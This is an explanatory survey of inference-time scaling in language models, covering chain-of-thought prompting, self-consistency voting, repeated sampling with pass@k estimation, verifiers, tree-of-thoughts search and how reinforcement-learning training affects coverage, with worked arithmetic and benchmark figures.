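# Chain-of-thought, self-consistency and repeated sampling: what was known about inference scaling before o1

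## Ways to spend more computation on an answer, and how to measure the gain

Inference scaling means getting better answers from a trained language model by using more computation on each question, without changing the model. Some researchers call it "test-time scaling". Training is a long computation that sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Inference compute is the computation the trained model then uses to produce each answer. Raschka (2026), in *Categories of Inference-Time Scaling for Improved LLM Reasoning*, writes that every major provider of language models now relies on some version of inference scaling.

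Spending more computation on an answer became widely known as an approach in September 2024 with OpenAI's o1 model, but the main methods are older. Four papers introduced or measured them: *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, by Wei, Wang and colleagues (January 2022); *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (March 2022); *Tree of Thoughts* (May 2023); and *Large Language Monkeys*, by Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (July 2024).

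### How a model produces an answer, and what it costs

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, each of which may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. A separate procedure then picks one token and appends it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. Each run adds one token to the answer, until an end marker appears or the text reaches a length limit.

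The simplest way to choose tokens is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, so the same prompt yields the same answer every time. That answer may not be the most probable one overall, because a likely first token can lead to an unlikely continuation (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024, *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*).

The alternative is to draw each token at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature, τ, controls how random the draw is. A token with score s has a probability proportional to exp(s/τ). If two tokens' scores differ by 2, the odds between them are about 7 to 1 at a temperature of 1, about 55 to 1 at 0.5, and under 3 to 1 at 2. As τ approaches zero, the draw turns into greedy decoding. A sample is one complete attempt at a problem, drawn at a temperature above zero because otherwise a second attempt would repeat the first.

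Brown and colleagues estimate that a model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per weight for each token, plus a number that grows with the length of the preceding text. A model with 8 billion weights therefore needs at least 16 billion operations per token. A 200-token answer takes about 3.2 trillion operations, and a 2,000-token answer takes a little over ten times as many. A second attempt takes about as many as the first, except that the model doesn't have to process the question again.

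### Three ways to spend more

A model can spend more computation on one longer attempt, usually by writing a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps before its final answer. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) gave an early sign that written steps help. A 6-billion-weight model solved 20.6% of the test problems when trained on grade-school maths problems with worked solutions, and 5.2% when trained to give the final answer directly.

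A model can also make many independent attempts at a question. Each starts from scratch, so a mistake in one doesn't affect the others. In a single long attempt, later steps build on earlier ones, and Cobbe and colleagues observed that a solution soon becomes unrecoverable once it goes off course.

The remaining option is to search over partial solutions. The model proposes several possible next steps, a scoring procedure rates the resulting partial solutions, and the search continues from the better ones. This uses less computation on attempts that have already gone wrong, provided the scores are reasonably accurate.

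Surveys group these methods slightly differently. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) uses the labels sequential, parallel and hybrid. Welleck and colleagues add a separate group for refinement, where a model revises its own draft. A revision builds on the text before it, so in terms of computation it resembles one longer attempt.

Counting only generated tokens understates the computation a search uses if a large model scores its candidates. Welleck and colleagues calculate that a search keeping 16 partial solutions and expanding each in 64 ways at every step generates as many tokens as sampling 1,024 full solutions. But the token count leaves out scoring, which the search requires after every step and independent sampling requires only once per finished solution.

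### Coverage and selection

When a model generates many samples per problem, the user benefits only if both coverage and selection go well. Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one of k samples is correct. Selection means choosing one answer to return, and Brown and colleagues call success at this "precision".

A verifier is anything that judges whether a sample is correct, such as a proof checker, a trained scoring model or a set of unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. An oracle is a perfect verifier. In experiments, the oracle is often the benchmark's answer key, which is not available for new questions. Coverage is therefore the score a system would get if an oracle chose among its samples.

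In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, on HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written programming problems with unit tests. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample each. With 100 samples each, at least one program passed the tests on 70.2% of the problems.

Codex-S, a version with further training, solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample and 77.5% when the tests were used to pick a correct answer from 100 samples. Chen and colleagues also tried choosing from the samples without the tests, by taking the one with the highest average token log-probability. This raised the one-sample score to 44.5%, about a sixth of the gain possible with the tests. Ranking samples by total instead of average log-probability could do slightly worse than picking one at random.

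### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Take one problem, and let p be the probability that a single sample solves it. A sample fails with probability 1 − p. If the samples are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each sample independently has a probability p = 0.01 of being correct, the chance that at least one is correct is 9.6% with ten samples, about 63% with 100, and more than 99.99% with 1,000. If p is zero, taking more samples doesn't help.

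A benchmark mixes problems with different values of p, and its coverage is the average of this expression over all of them. Two models with the same average accuracy on one attempt can therefore have different coverage. For example, one model might have a 1% chance of solving each problem, while another always solves one problem in a hundred and never solves the rest. Both score 1% on a single attempt, but with 100 samples the first reaches 63% coverage and the second stays at 1%.

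Researchers do not know p, so they have to estimate coverage from samples. In code generation the name for coverage is pass@k. The obvious method is to draw k samples per problem and count the problems with a success, but the result varies a lot from run to run. Chen and colleagues instead drew a larger number n of samples (200, for k up to 100), counted the c correct ones, and computed for each problem

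1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain no correct one. Any particular group of k fails entirely with probability (1 − p)^k, and the fraction averages over every group, so on average the estimate comes out at exactly 1 − (1 − p)^k. That is what makes it unbiased. The final figure is the mean over problems.

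Chen and colleagues showed that putting the observed success rate, c/n, into the single-problem formula gives estimates that are too low on average. The formula's curve flattens as p rises, so an overcount of successes adds less to the estimate than an equal undercount takes away. With p = 0.01, n = 200 and k = 100, the estimate averages about 55%, while the true value is 63%. The bias shrinks as n grows, so a study that draws more samples can report better results for that reason alone. The unbiased version became standard. Brown and colleagues adopted it, and *CodeForge-MA*, a code generation paper from October 2026, still uses it.

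### Early results: Hex, GSM8K and AlphaCode

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) tested the trade-off between training compute and inference compute before anyone had measured it carefully in language models. Jones trained about 200 networks to play Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The networks were trained with AlphaZero, which learns through self-play and uses a tree search to look ahead. On a 9×9 board, Jones varied the search during play from 1 to 512 nodes, or positions. Larger searches made the same network considerably stronger, up to a plateau. At a fixed playing strength, each tenfold increase in training compute reduced the search needed by a factor of about 15, down to the minimum of one node.

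Jones had expected a given improvement to take much less inference compute than training compute, and explained the near-parity by noting that search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to work for all of them. The same ratio may not hold for language. Welleck and colleagues point out that a game such as Go divides naturally into moves and ends in a reliable win or loss. Written answers often have neither property.

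Cobbe and colleagues built GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps to solve, and used it to train a verifier, a separate model that recognises good solutions. They first trained a generator briefly on the worked solutions. Then they drew 100 solutions from it per training problem, labelled each as right or wrong by its final answer alone, and trained the verifier to predict the label. At test time, the system drew 100 solutions and returned the one the verifier scored highest.

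A 6-billion-weight generator with a verifier of the same size slightly outperformed a single answer from a 175-billion-weight model, a gain that Cobbe and colleagues compared to a thirtyfold increase in model size. However, the smaller system used more computation per answer. Assuming two operations per weight and solutions of similar length, generating 100 attempts with the small model takes about 3.4 times as much computation as generating one with the large model. Having the verifier read all 100 raises the ratio to nearly 7. The result is good evidence that inference compute can substitute for model size, but it doesn't show that the substitution reduces the computation needed per answer.

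Performance rose with more samples up to 400 solutions per problem, then fell. Cobbe and colleagues attributed the fall to wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. Because the system returns the highest-scoring solution, more samples give it more chances to pick one of these. Cobbe and colleagues also found that as they trained the generator for longer, its single-attempt accuracy kept improving while its coverage at 100 samples dropped, because the model grew overconfident and its attempts became less varied.

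Still, later work with verifiers improved on the original result. Cobbe and colleagues had extrapolated that a model trained only on GSM8K would need 10^16 weights to solve 80% of the problems. *TinyGSM* (2023) reached 81.5% with a 1.3-billion-weight generator and a verifier. Much of the gain came from better training data, which raised the generator's score from 44.6% to 68.2% before the verifier was added.

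AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming contests, used the largest sample counts of the period. In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) generated up to a million programs per problem but allowed only ten submissions. The system ran each program on the example tests in the problem statement and discarded those that failed, about 99% of the total. It then grouped the remaining programs by their behaviour on further inputs and submitted one from each of the largest groups. Li, Choi and colleagues measured performance with 10@k, the share of problems solved with ten submissions chosen from k samples.

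| Samples per problem | Problems solved with ten submissions |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 21.0% |
| 10,000 | 26.2% |
| 100,000 | 31.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 34.2% |

These figures are for the 41-billion-weight model on the validation set. The growth is roughly log-linear, meaning each tenfold increase in samples adds a similar number of percentage points, although the last increase added less than half as much as the one before. Li and colleagues noted that the computation required quickly becomes prohibitive and that larger models gained more from each tenfold increase. Without the filter, the score stayed flat as samples increased. Even with filtering and grouping, it remained far below the score with perfect selection.

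"Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode" also measured how often wrong programs pass the tests. The researchers took 50 HumanEval problems for which a smaller model had produced a passing program, and read one such program for each. About 30% were wrong. For their own benchmark, they generated extra tests, which cut the rate from 62% to 4%. Weak tests matter more as k, the number of samples per problem, grows, because each extra sample is another chance for a faulty program to pass.

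### Four questions for any inference-scaling result

- What did the researchers vary? Ideally only the amount of inference compute changes, but the best settings change with it. For one Codex model, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for a single sample and 0.8 for 100. An experiment that uses 0.8 throughout will understate the single-attempt score and so exaggerate the gain.

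- Over what range? A rise between 1 and 100 samples is weak evidence about 10,000. The GSM8K verifier would have looked like a steady success to anyone who stopped at 400.

- Did rival methods have the same budget? Comparing 40 samples with one greedy answer can show that extra compute helps, but not that a particular way of spending it is best. Welleck and colleagues make the point with Monte Carlo tree search, an elaborate form of search that may perform well until it has to work with the same number of tokens as plain parallel sampling.

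- Who or what picked the answer? If an oracle did, the figure is coverage, and a user without the answer key should expect less. Finding the correct sample in a large pool is still difficult: *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) names it as one of two bottlenecks that limit the use of parallel sampling, along with the delay of generating so many solutions.

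## Chain-of-thought prompting: one longer attempt

In January 2022, Wei and colleagues at Google showed that a large language model will write out its reasoning if the prompt contains a few examples that do the same. Their method builds on few-shot prompting, in which the prompt lists several solved questions before the new one and the model continues the pattern. Wei and colleagues added the working between each question and its answer. In one of their examples, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, and the question is how many he has now. The ordinary version gives only the answer, 11, while the chain-of-thought version first states that Roger started with 5 balls, that 2 cans of 3 make 6, and that 5 + 6 = 11.

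The new question in the paper's illustration is about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when prompted with the ordinary example. When prompted with the worked example, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and correctly answered 9.

The researchers wrote eight worked examples by hand and used the same eight on four of their five maths benchmarks. They did no training and used greedy decoding, so the model produced one chain and one answer per question. The extra inference compute went into processing a longer prompt and generating a longer reply.

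### Which models and problems gained

PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, solved 17.9% of the GSM8K word problems with ordinary prompting and 56.9% with chains of thought. The previous best result was 55%, from a specially trained GPT-3 with Cobbe and colleagues' verifier. Chains of thought raised the score of GPT-3, with 175 billion weights and no special training, from 15.6% to 46.9%.

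Small models gained nothing or got worse. The score of an 8-billion-weight version of LaMDA, another Google model, fell from 3.2% to 1.6%. Wei and colleagues observed that models of this size wrote fluent but illogical chains, and concluded that the method helps only in models with around 100 billion weights or more. In their own results, the threshold was somewhat lower for PaLM, whose 62-billion-weight version tripled its score from 9.6% to 29.9%.

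Chain-of-thought prompting helped little on problems that need only one step. On a set of one-operation problems, PaLM 540B scored 94.1% with or without it, and GPT-3 dropped from 90.9% to 88.8%. Those scores left little room for improvement, but the largest LaMDA model, with 137 billion weights, had more room and rose only from 73.2% to 76.2%. On a set of multi-step problems, the same model rose from 7.6% to 44.9%.

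### Equations, dots and answers given first

A chain of thought changes several things at once, so Wei and colleagues tested three altered versions of the prompt to find out which changes mattered. The table shows the results for LaMDA 137B on GSM8K and on MAWPS, an easier collection that includes the one-operation problems.

| Prompt | GSM8K | MAWPS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (answer only) | 6.5% | 43.2% |
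| Chain of thought | 14.3% | 57.9% |
| Equation only, then answer | 5.4% | 50.1% |
| Dots, then answer | 6.4% | 41.3% |
| Answer, then reasoning | 6.1% | 43.6% |

With the equation-only prompt, the model writes a single equation before its answer. This helped on MAWPS, where the equation often follows directly from the question, but not on GSM8K. In one problem, Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of a game and 25% more in the next 20. LaMDA wrote (4 + 20 × 0.25) = 6, which wrongly multiplies the minutes by the percentage. It also made an arithmetic error, as the expression equals 9, which happens to be the correct answer. With a chain of thought, the model worked out the second score as 5 and added it to the first.

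Putting the reasoning after the answer keeps the worked examples in the prompt but prevents the reasoning the model generates from affecting its answer. Accuracy stayed near the baseline, so the examples don't help merely by activating relevant knowledge.

Wei and colleagues used the dots to test whether extra computation alone was enough to improve accuracy. The model wrote a row of dots before answering, which gave it more tokens to process but no intermediate results. Accuracy again matched the baseline, so they rejected extra computation as the explanation. But the model wrote only as many dots as the equation had characters. A chain in full sentences is usually longer, so the dots usually gave the model less computation than a real chain would.

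### Why written steps can help

Chain-of-thought prompting can also work without worked examples. Later in 2022, Kojima and colleagues introduced zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting, which replaces the examples with the instruction "let's think step by step". In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) cite this result and findings that even examples with incorrect reasoning can help. They argue that writing intermediate steps matters at least as much as what the examples teach.

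Their explanation starts from the structure of the transformer, the type of neural network behind these models. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, and information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. If a calculation needs more consecutive steps than the layers can carry out, the model can't finish it in one pass. But if the model writes an intermediate result as a token, that result enters the first layer on the next pass, and the calculation can continue.

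Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much written steps add to what a transformer can solve, given an input of length n. Without them, it can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, which circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows only polynomially with n. Adding steps in proportion to log n helps little. With steps in proportion to n, a transformer can simulate any finite-state machine, a device that reads its input one symbol at a time and moves among a fixed set of states. With a polynomial number of steps, it can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

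Li and colleagues proved a similar result by constructing a transformer for any circuit with T logic gates. At each step, the transformer looks up the two inputs of the next gate, computes the gate's output and writes it as a token. After T steps it has evaluated the whole circuit, however many stages the circuit has.

Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on tasks of this kind, such as combining a long series of rearrangements of five objects, which is like following a ball under five shuffled cups. Without written steps, accuracy was mostly around 20%, no better than guessing, but the models solved the task when they wrote out the arrangement after each shuffle. In a control experiment, models were trained to predict the same intermediate arrangements, but their predictions were not fed back in. These models did worse than those that wrote out the steps, so the advantage didn't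 come only from the additional training data.

The theory fits the dots result, as Li and colleagues note, because a dot carries no intermediate result back to the first layer. The theory is weaker evidence about why PaLM improved on GSM8K. The theorems show that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them, and they concern inputs that grow without limit, while GSM8K problems are short. The theorems also depend on unproved but widely held conjectures in complexity theory, and Merrill and Sabharwal's positive results assume a slightly modified transformer. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview, likewise reports that known results tend to place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰, and that chains take them beyond it.

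### Later experiments with meaningless tokens

Dots can still help with work that a model can do in parallel. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Pfau, Merrill and Bowman trained a small transformer to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero. Each item was a short string of digits, and the sums ignored carrying. With lists of 12 items, the model reached 100% accuracy with dots before the answer and 66%, close to chance, without them. Each dot gave the network another position where it could add one pair of items, and a later layer could then check for a third item that brought the sum to zero.

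The model learned to use the dots only when half of its training data consisted of written solutions that split the problem into independent pair sums. When Pfau and colleagues trained it on dots alone, accuracy stayed at about 71%, no better than without dots. Written solutions in which later steps depended on earlier ones didn't teach it to use the dots either. In theory, too, a transformer given a polynomial number of dots can still solve only problems in TC⁰.

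Some newer models benefit from filler without any such training. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 answer 907 mostly easy competition problems with no written reasoning. It solved 45% of them, and 51% when the prompt listed the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. GPT-4 and GPT-4o showed no gain from filler on a separate set of arithmetic problems. With 12,000 tokens for reasoning, Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of the competition problems, so reasoning helped far more than filler.

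*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports a larger effect in DeepSeek V3, an openly available model. Filler raised its accuracy on small systems of equations from 31% to 61%. The researchers decoded the model's internal states and found the intermediate values spread across the filler positions, in the same order by layer as when the model answered without filler. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. The dots seem to give the model more room to compute within a single pass without replacing consecutive steps. Wei and colleagues were right that dots did not help the models of 2022, but extra tokens without content can help some models on some tasks.

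### The missing curve for chain length

Wei and colleagues plotted accuracy against model size. They never made the same model write chains of different lengths on the same problems, so their results don't show how accuracy changes as inference compute grows. Their closest test compared the original worked examples with deliberately concise ones, and two writing styles are too few to establish a trend. LaMDA 137B scored 11.1% on GSM8K with the concise examples, against 14.3% with the originals, but did slightly better with the concise ones on three easier benchmarks.

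Chains did get longer on longer problems. In one test, PaLM 540B had to join the last letters of the words in a name, and all the worked examples used two-word names. It solved 63% of the four-word cases with chains of thought, while ordinary prompting failed. This shows that a model can continue a procedure beyond the length of its examples, but not that more steps on the same problem would help.

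In a rough comparison on GSM8K, writing a short chain of thought was a better use of inference compute than running a larger model. PaLM 62B scored 29.9% with a chain of thought, while PaLM 540B scored 17.9% without one. Each token from the larger model takes nearly nine times as much computation. Ignoring the prompt, the smaller model can write about 50 tokens, enough for a short chain, with the computation the larger one uses for a six-token answer.

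### What o1 added

OpenAI trained o1 to produce a long chain of thought through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts and training raises the probability of those that earn a reward. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 learned to correct its mistakes, break difficult steps into simpler ones, and try a different approach when one wasn't working. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 results* describes o1 as applying the "let's think step by step" idea during both training and inference.

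The post also plotted accuracy against inference compute, which the 2022 work had not done. The graph shows o1's single-attempt accuracy on the AIME, a difficult American school maths exam, with compute on a logarithmic scale. A second graph plots the same accuracy against the compute used for reinforcement learning. Accuracy rises steadily in both, but OpenAI gave no values for the compute axes, so readers can't calculate how much compute each additional point of accuracy took.

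On the 2024 AIME, o1 averaged 74% with one sample per problem. Taking the most common answer among 64 samples raised this to 83%, and using a learned scoring function to choose among 1,000 samples raised it to 93%. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, averaged 12% according to the main text and 9.3% according to the appendix, where voting over 64 samples raised it to only 13.4%. Inference compute alone can't explain most of the gap between the two models, because o1 was also trained differently. The gains from 74% to 83% and 93% required no further training of o1, although reaching 93% also required a trained scorer.

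### Does the training add ability?

Reinforcement learning could teach a model to solve new problems, or it could increase the likelihood of good chains of thought that the model could already produce. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by comparing the coverage, or pass@k, of openly available models before and after training that rewards correct final answers.

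The trained models did better with one sample. As the number of samples, k, rose into the tens or hundreds, the original models overtook them on every maths benchmark tested. On Minerva, one of these benchmarks, a 32-billion-parameter original model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 samples. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training made correct chains easier to find but reduced the range of problems the model could solve.

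A made-up example shows how both can happen. Suppose training raises the chance that a single sample solves problem A from 5% to 60%, but lowers the chance for problem B from 2% to 0.01%. Average accuracy on one sample rises from 3.5% to 30%. With 128 samples, the original model will almost certainly solve A and has a 92% chance of solving B, while the trained model has about a 1% chance of solving B.

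Lucky guesses could inflate the original models' scores, since pass@k in maths checks only the final answer. To check, Yue and colleagues read the chains for the 25 hardest GSM8K problems that the original model had solved. For 24 of them, at least one chain was correct. They also found that distillation, which trains a model on the output of a stronger one, could extend the range of problems a model can solve.

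Later experiments gave mixed results. *Beyond Pass@1* (2025) reports that standard reinforcement learning beat the original model on AIME problems at every k up to 1,024, but fell behind it at large k on MATH-500, another maths benchmark. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems during training. Some that the original model had failed in all 256 samples became solvable, but others stopped being solvable and increasingly offset these gains, so a fall in the overall score can hide real gains. When the researchers trained only on cases where none of eight attempts had succeeded, pass@256 rose above the original model's level.

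Even so, failing 256 times doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem. If each sample has a 0.1% chance of success, all 256 will fail about 77% of the time. Some of the apparently new abilities may be very rare successes that training made common. For a user who draws only a few samples, that change is still a large improvement. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes the current consensus as a compromise in which training mostly sharpens what a model can already do, but may produce new behaviour on problems at the edge of its ability.

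### When a longer attempt beats a fresh one

Earlier studies cited in *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (Hasan, Jain and Samin, 2026) found that the gains from continued reasoning can level off, and that it can even make results worse. Hasan and colleagues gave four recent models 57 olympiad-level proof problems and a budget of eight blocks of 200,000 tokens each. A model could use the whole budget on one attempt, repeatedly criticising and revising its proof, or divide it among several fresh attempts.

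They split success into finding a workable strategy and turning it into a full proof. Let α be the chance of finding a strategy in any one block, and let ε(j) be the chance of completing the proof within j blocks, counting the block in which the model finds the strategy. The probability of success within K blocks is then the sum, over k from 1 to K, of

α(1 − α)^(k−1) · ε(K − k + 1).

If the model always completes the proof in the block where it finds the strategy, every ε is 1 and the sum becomes 1 − (1 − α)^K, the formula for K independent attempts. One long attempt and several short ones then do equally well. If completion takes longer than that block, starting again loses useful progress.

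The GPT models were close to the first case. Given a strategy of at most 25 words, GPT-5.5 completed 162 of 171 proofs within one block and only six more within eight. Claude Opus 4.8 benefited more from extra time to finish its proofs. Accounting for completion time reduced the typical error in predicting its single long attempts from 7.2 to 2.9 solved trials out of 171.

For groups of fresh attempts, these results measure coverage but not selection. A single long attempt needs no selection because it produces only one final proof.

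## Majority voting and tree search: combining several attempts

A single chain of thought gives the model one chance to get every step right. In March 2022, two months after the chain-of-thought paper, *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* replaced the single chain with a vote. The model writes several chains at a temperature above zero, a program reads the final answer from each, and the most common answer wins. For m samples with final answers a₁, …, aₘ, the method returns the answer a that maximises

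Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a),

where the sum runs over all m samples, and 1(aᵢ = a) equals 1 if sample i ended in the answer a and 0 if it didn't. Each sample has one vote, whatever reasoning led to it.

The method relies on correct chains agreeing more often than incorrect ones. In one of the paper's examples, Henry cycles 60 miles, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the question is how far apart the stops are. With greedy decoding, PaLM subtracted only the first 20 miles and answered 40. Two sampled chains reached the correct answer of 25, one by calculating 60 − 20 − 15 and the other by placing the second stop at mile 45 and subtracting 20.

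The Google researchers tested four models without further training. They drew 40 samples per question and averaged the results over ten runs. The table shows accuracy on the GSM8K word problems.

| Model | One greedy chain | Vote over 40 chains |
|---|---|---|
| UL2, 20 billion weights | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| LaMDA, 137 billion | 17.1% | 27.7% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion (code-davinci-002) | 60.1% | 78.0% |
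| PaLM, 540 billion | 56.5% | 74.4% |

The table compares 40 chains with one, but a fairer test used 40 answers on both sides. The team shuffled the worked examples in LaMDA's prompt 40 ways, took one greedy answer from each version and chose the most common answer. Accuracy reached only 19.2%, against 27.7% for 40 sampled chains, so the variety that sampling produces matters as well as the number of votes.

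The researchers measured accuracy at 1, 5, 10, 20 and 40 samples. They advised users to start with 5 or 10, which bring most of the improvement with much less computation. Voting also requires answers that a program can match, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters, so it is hard to apply to proofs or essays, where two correct answers will rarely be identical.

### Why voting levels off

Suppose each sample independently gives answer a with probability pₐ. As the number of samples grows, the share of votes for a approaches pₐ, so majority voting converges on the model's most probable answer, whether or not it is correct.

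Suppose a model attempts two problems. On problem A, it gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of three wrong answers 20% of the time. On problem B, it gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, and the other 25% of its samples are all different wrong answers. If ties break at random, the vote is correct with roughly these probabilities:

| Samples | Problem A | Problem B |
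|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 30% |
| 5 | 51% | 33% |
| 40 | 89% | 13% |
| 100 | 99% | 4% |
| Limit | 100% | 0% |

Five votes help slightly even on problem B, because they discard the scattered answers, but with more samples the common wrong answer wins the vote. Coverage is still nearly perfect with 40 samples, since the chance of missing the right answer every time is 0.7^40, or less than one in a million, but majority voting fails to select that answer.

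On a benchmark split equally between these two kinds of problem, accuracy would rise from 35% with one sample to about 51% with 40, then settle at 50% as more are added. In general, the accuracy of voting levels off at the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is correct. Brown and colleagues later observed this plateau with up to 10,000 samples per problem.

Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reasoning in Token Economies* that when there are only two possible answers, the right one needs a probability above 50% to win the vote in the long run. They also show that the vote converges slowly when the probability is close to 50%. On a set of questions where the majority answer was wrong, they found that accuracy fell as they added samples.

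### Voting on newer models

Voting can correct fewer errors when a model is already nearly always right. In *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, Loo (2025) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The model solved 98% with one chain, 99.2% with three and 99.6% with 15, which used about 15 times as many tokens as one chain. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, 20 samples improved the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's score by 0.4 percentage points, or one more correct answer out of 250. Loo used another model call to pick the most consistent answer instead of counting votes, so the results may not exactly match those of a plain vote.

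Majority voting can raise average accuracy on a set of hard questions while lowering the chance of a correct answer on most of them. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 samples per question from two small models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Voting raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9%, but lowered its chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions. It raised Llama-3-8B's average from 27.3% to 31.3%, but lowered its chance on 65.7% of the questions. The averages rose because large gains on a minority of questions outweighed the more numerous losses. The Qwen result is more informative, because Llama's single-sample score was barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

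The Google team had found that agreement among samples correlated with accuracy on GSM8K, and suggested using it as a measure of confidence. It was a poor measure on GPQA Diamond, where Qwen's answer was right only 52.5% of the time when at least three quarters of its samples agreed. Bahuguna tried voting over all 64 samples only when the first eight disagreed, which saved samples but did not improve accuracy over voting on every question.

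Reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought, also gain little from more elaborate ways of combining attempts. *Think Deep, Think Fast* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared voting with methods such as repeated revision and having the model choose its own best answer. On two reasoning models, voting matched or beat nearly all of these methods, although extra samples added little. Revision beat voting on Llama-3.3-70B, which lacks this training. But even with a large inference budget, that model performed much worse than a version of itself trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model.

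Majority voting can choose a wrong answer even when some of the samples are correct. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) drew 16 samples per question from each of three open reasoning models on 150 recent maths contest questions. The vote was right in 78.4% of cases, while at least one sample was right in 87.7%. When the vote was wrong, the samples included a correct answer 43% of the time. Better selection could recover at most those cases, and the rest would need new attempts.

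Reasoning may also make wrong answers more alike, and so harder to outvote. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off, keeping the weights the same. The study drew eight samples per question on five benchmarks and measured how often two wrong answers to the same question matched. Reasoning raised this rate in all ten comparisons, including from 30% to 49% for the 32-billion-parameter model on MATH-500. When the comparison was limited to questions that both settings got wrong at least twice, the rate still rose in all nine cases with enough such questions, so the increase isn't simply due to reasoning leaving harder questions wrong.

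The effect on overall accuracy was small because reasoning also made errors rarer. The share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were correct fell from 37% to 14%. Across a wider set of eight models on MATH-500, voting over eight samples added 1.1 points for models that used reasoning and 3.5 for the others. Each gain closed about a quarter of the gap to a perfect score.

Counting some votes more than others hasn't helped much either. In 2022, weighting PaLM's votes by the length-adjusted probability of each chain gave 74.1% on GSM8K, against 74.4% for a plain vote. Althoubi tested 280 combinations of weighting method, model and benchmark, and none was significantly better than a plain vote.

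### Searching a tree of steps

Majority voting runs every chain to the end, even if its first step has made success impossible. In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao and colleagues had GPT-4 build solutions in stages and drop unpromising partial solutions. Their main test was the Game of 24, where the goal is to make 24 from four numbers, using each number once with addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9).

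The search has three rounds, one for each operation, and each round works as follows:

1. The model proposes possible next steps. For example, 13 − 9 = 4 leaves the numbers 4, 4 and 10, while 4 + 9 = 13 leaves 10, 13 and 13.
2. The model rates whether each set of remaining numbers can still make 24, as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". It does this three times per set to make the rating more reliable. Here 4, 4 and 10 can still work, but 10, 13 and 13 can't.
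3. A program keeps the five states with the best ratings and discards the others.

Given 4, 4 and 10, computing 10 − 4 = 6 leaves 4 and 6, and 4 × 6 = 24 solves the puzzle. The ratings can be imperfect, because a good state only needs to stay among the best five.

Yao and colleagues tested these methods on 100 fairly hard puzzles. A single chain of thought solved 4% on average, and voting over 100 chains solved 9%. At least one of the 100 chains was correct for 49% of the puzzles, and the tree search solved 74%. About 60% of the chains had already failed after their first step, which helps explain why checking steps early is useful.

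The 49% figure is the fairest one to compare with the tree's 74%. A short program can check that an equation uses each number once and equals 24, so a user with 100 chains can return any equation that passes instead of taking a vote or picking one at random. Most tasks have no such oracle. The 4% figure is also a less fair comparison because it comes from a method that uses far less computation than the tree.

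The two methods generated similar numbers of tokens per puzzle, about 5,500 for the tree and 6,700 for the 100 chains, but the tree cost more, at $0.74 per puzzle against $0.47. At the GPT-4 prices that Wang, Jain and colleagues list, the reported tokens for the chains do come to $0.47, but those for the tree come to only about $0.37. The tree's token count may therefore leave out part of the search. When they reran the experiment, the tree cost about $1.60 per puzzle.

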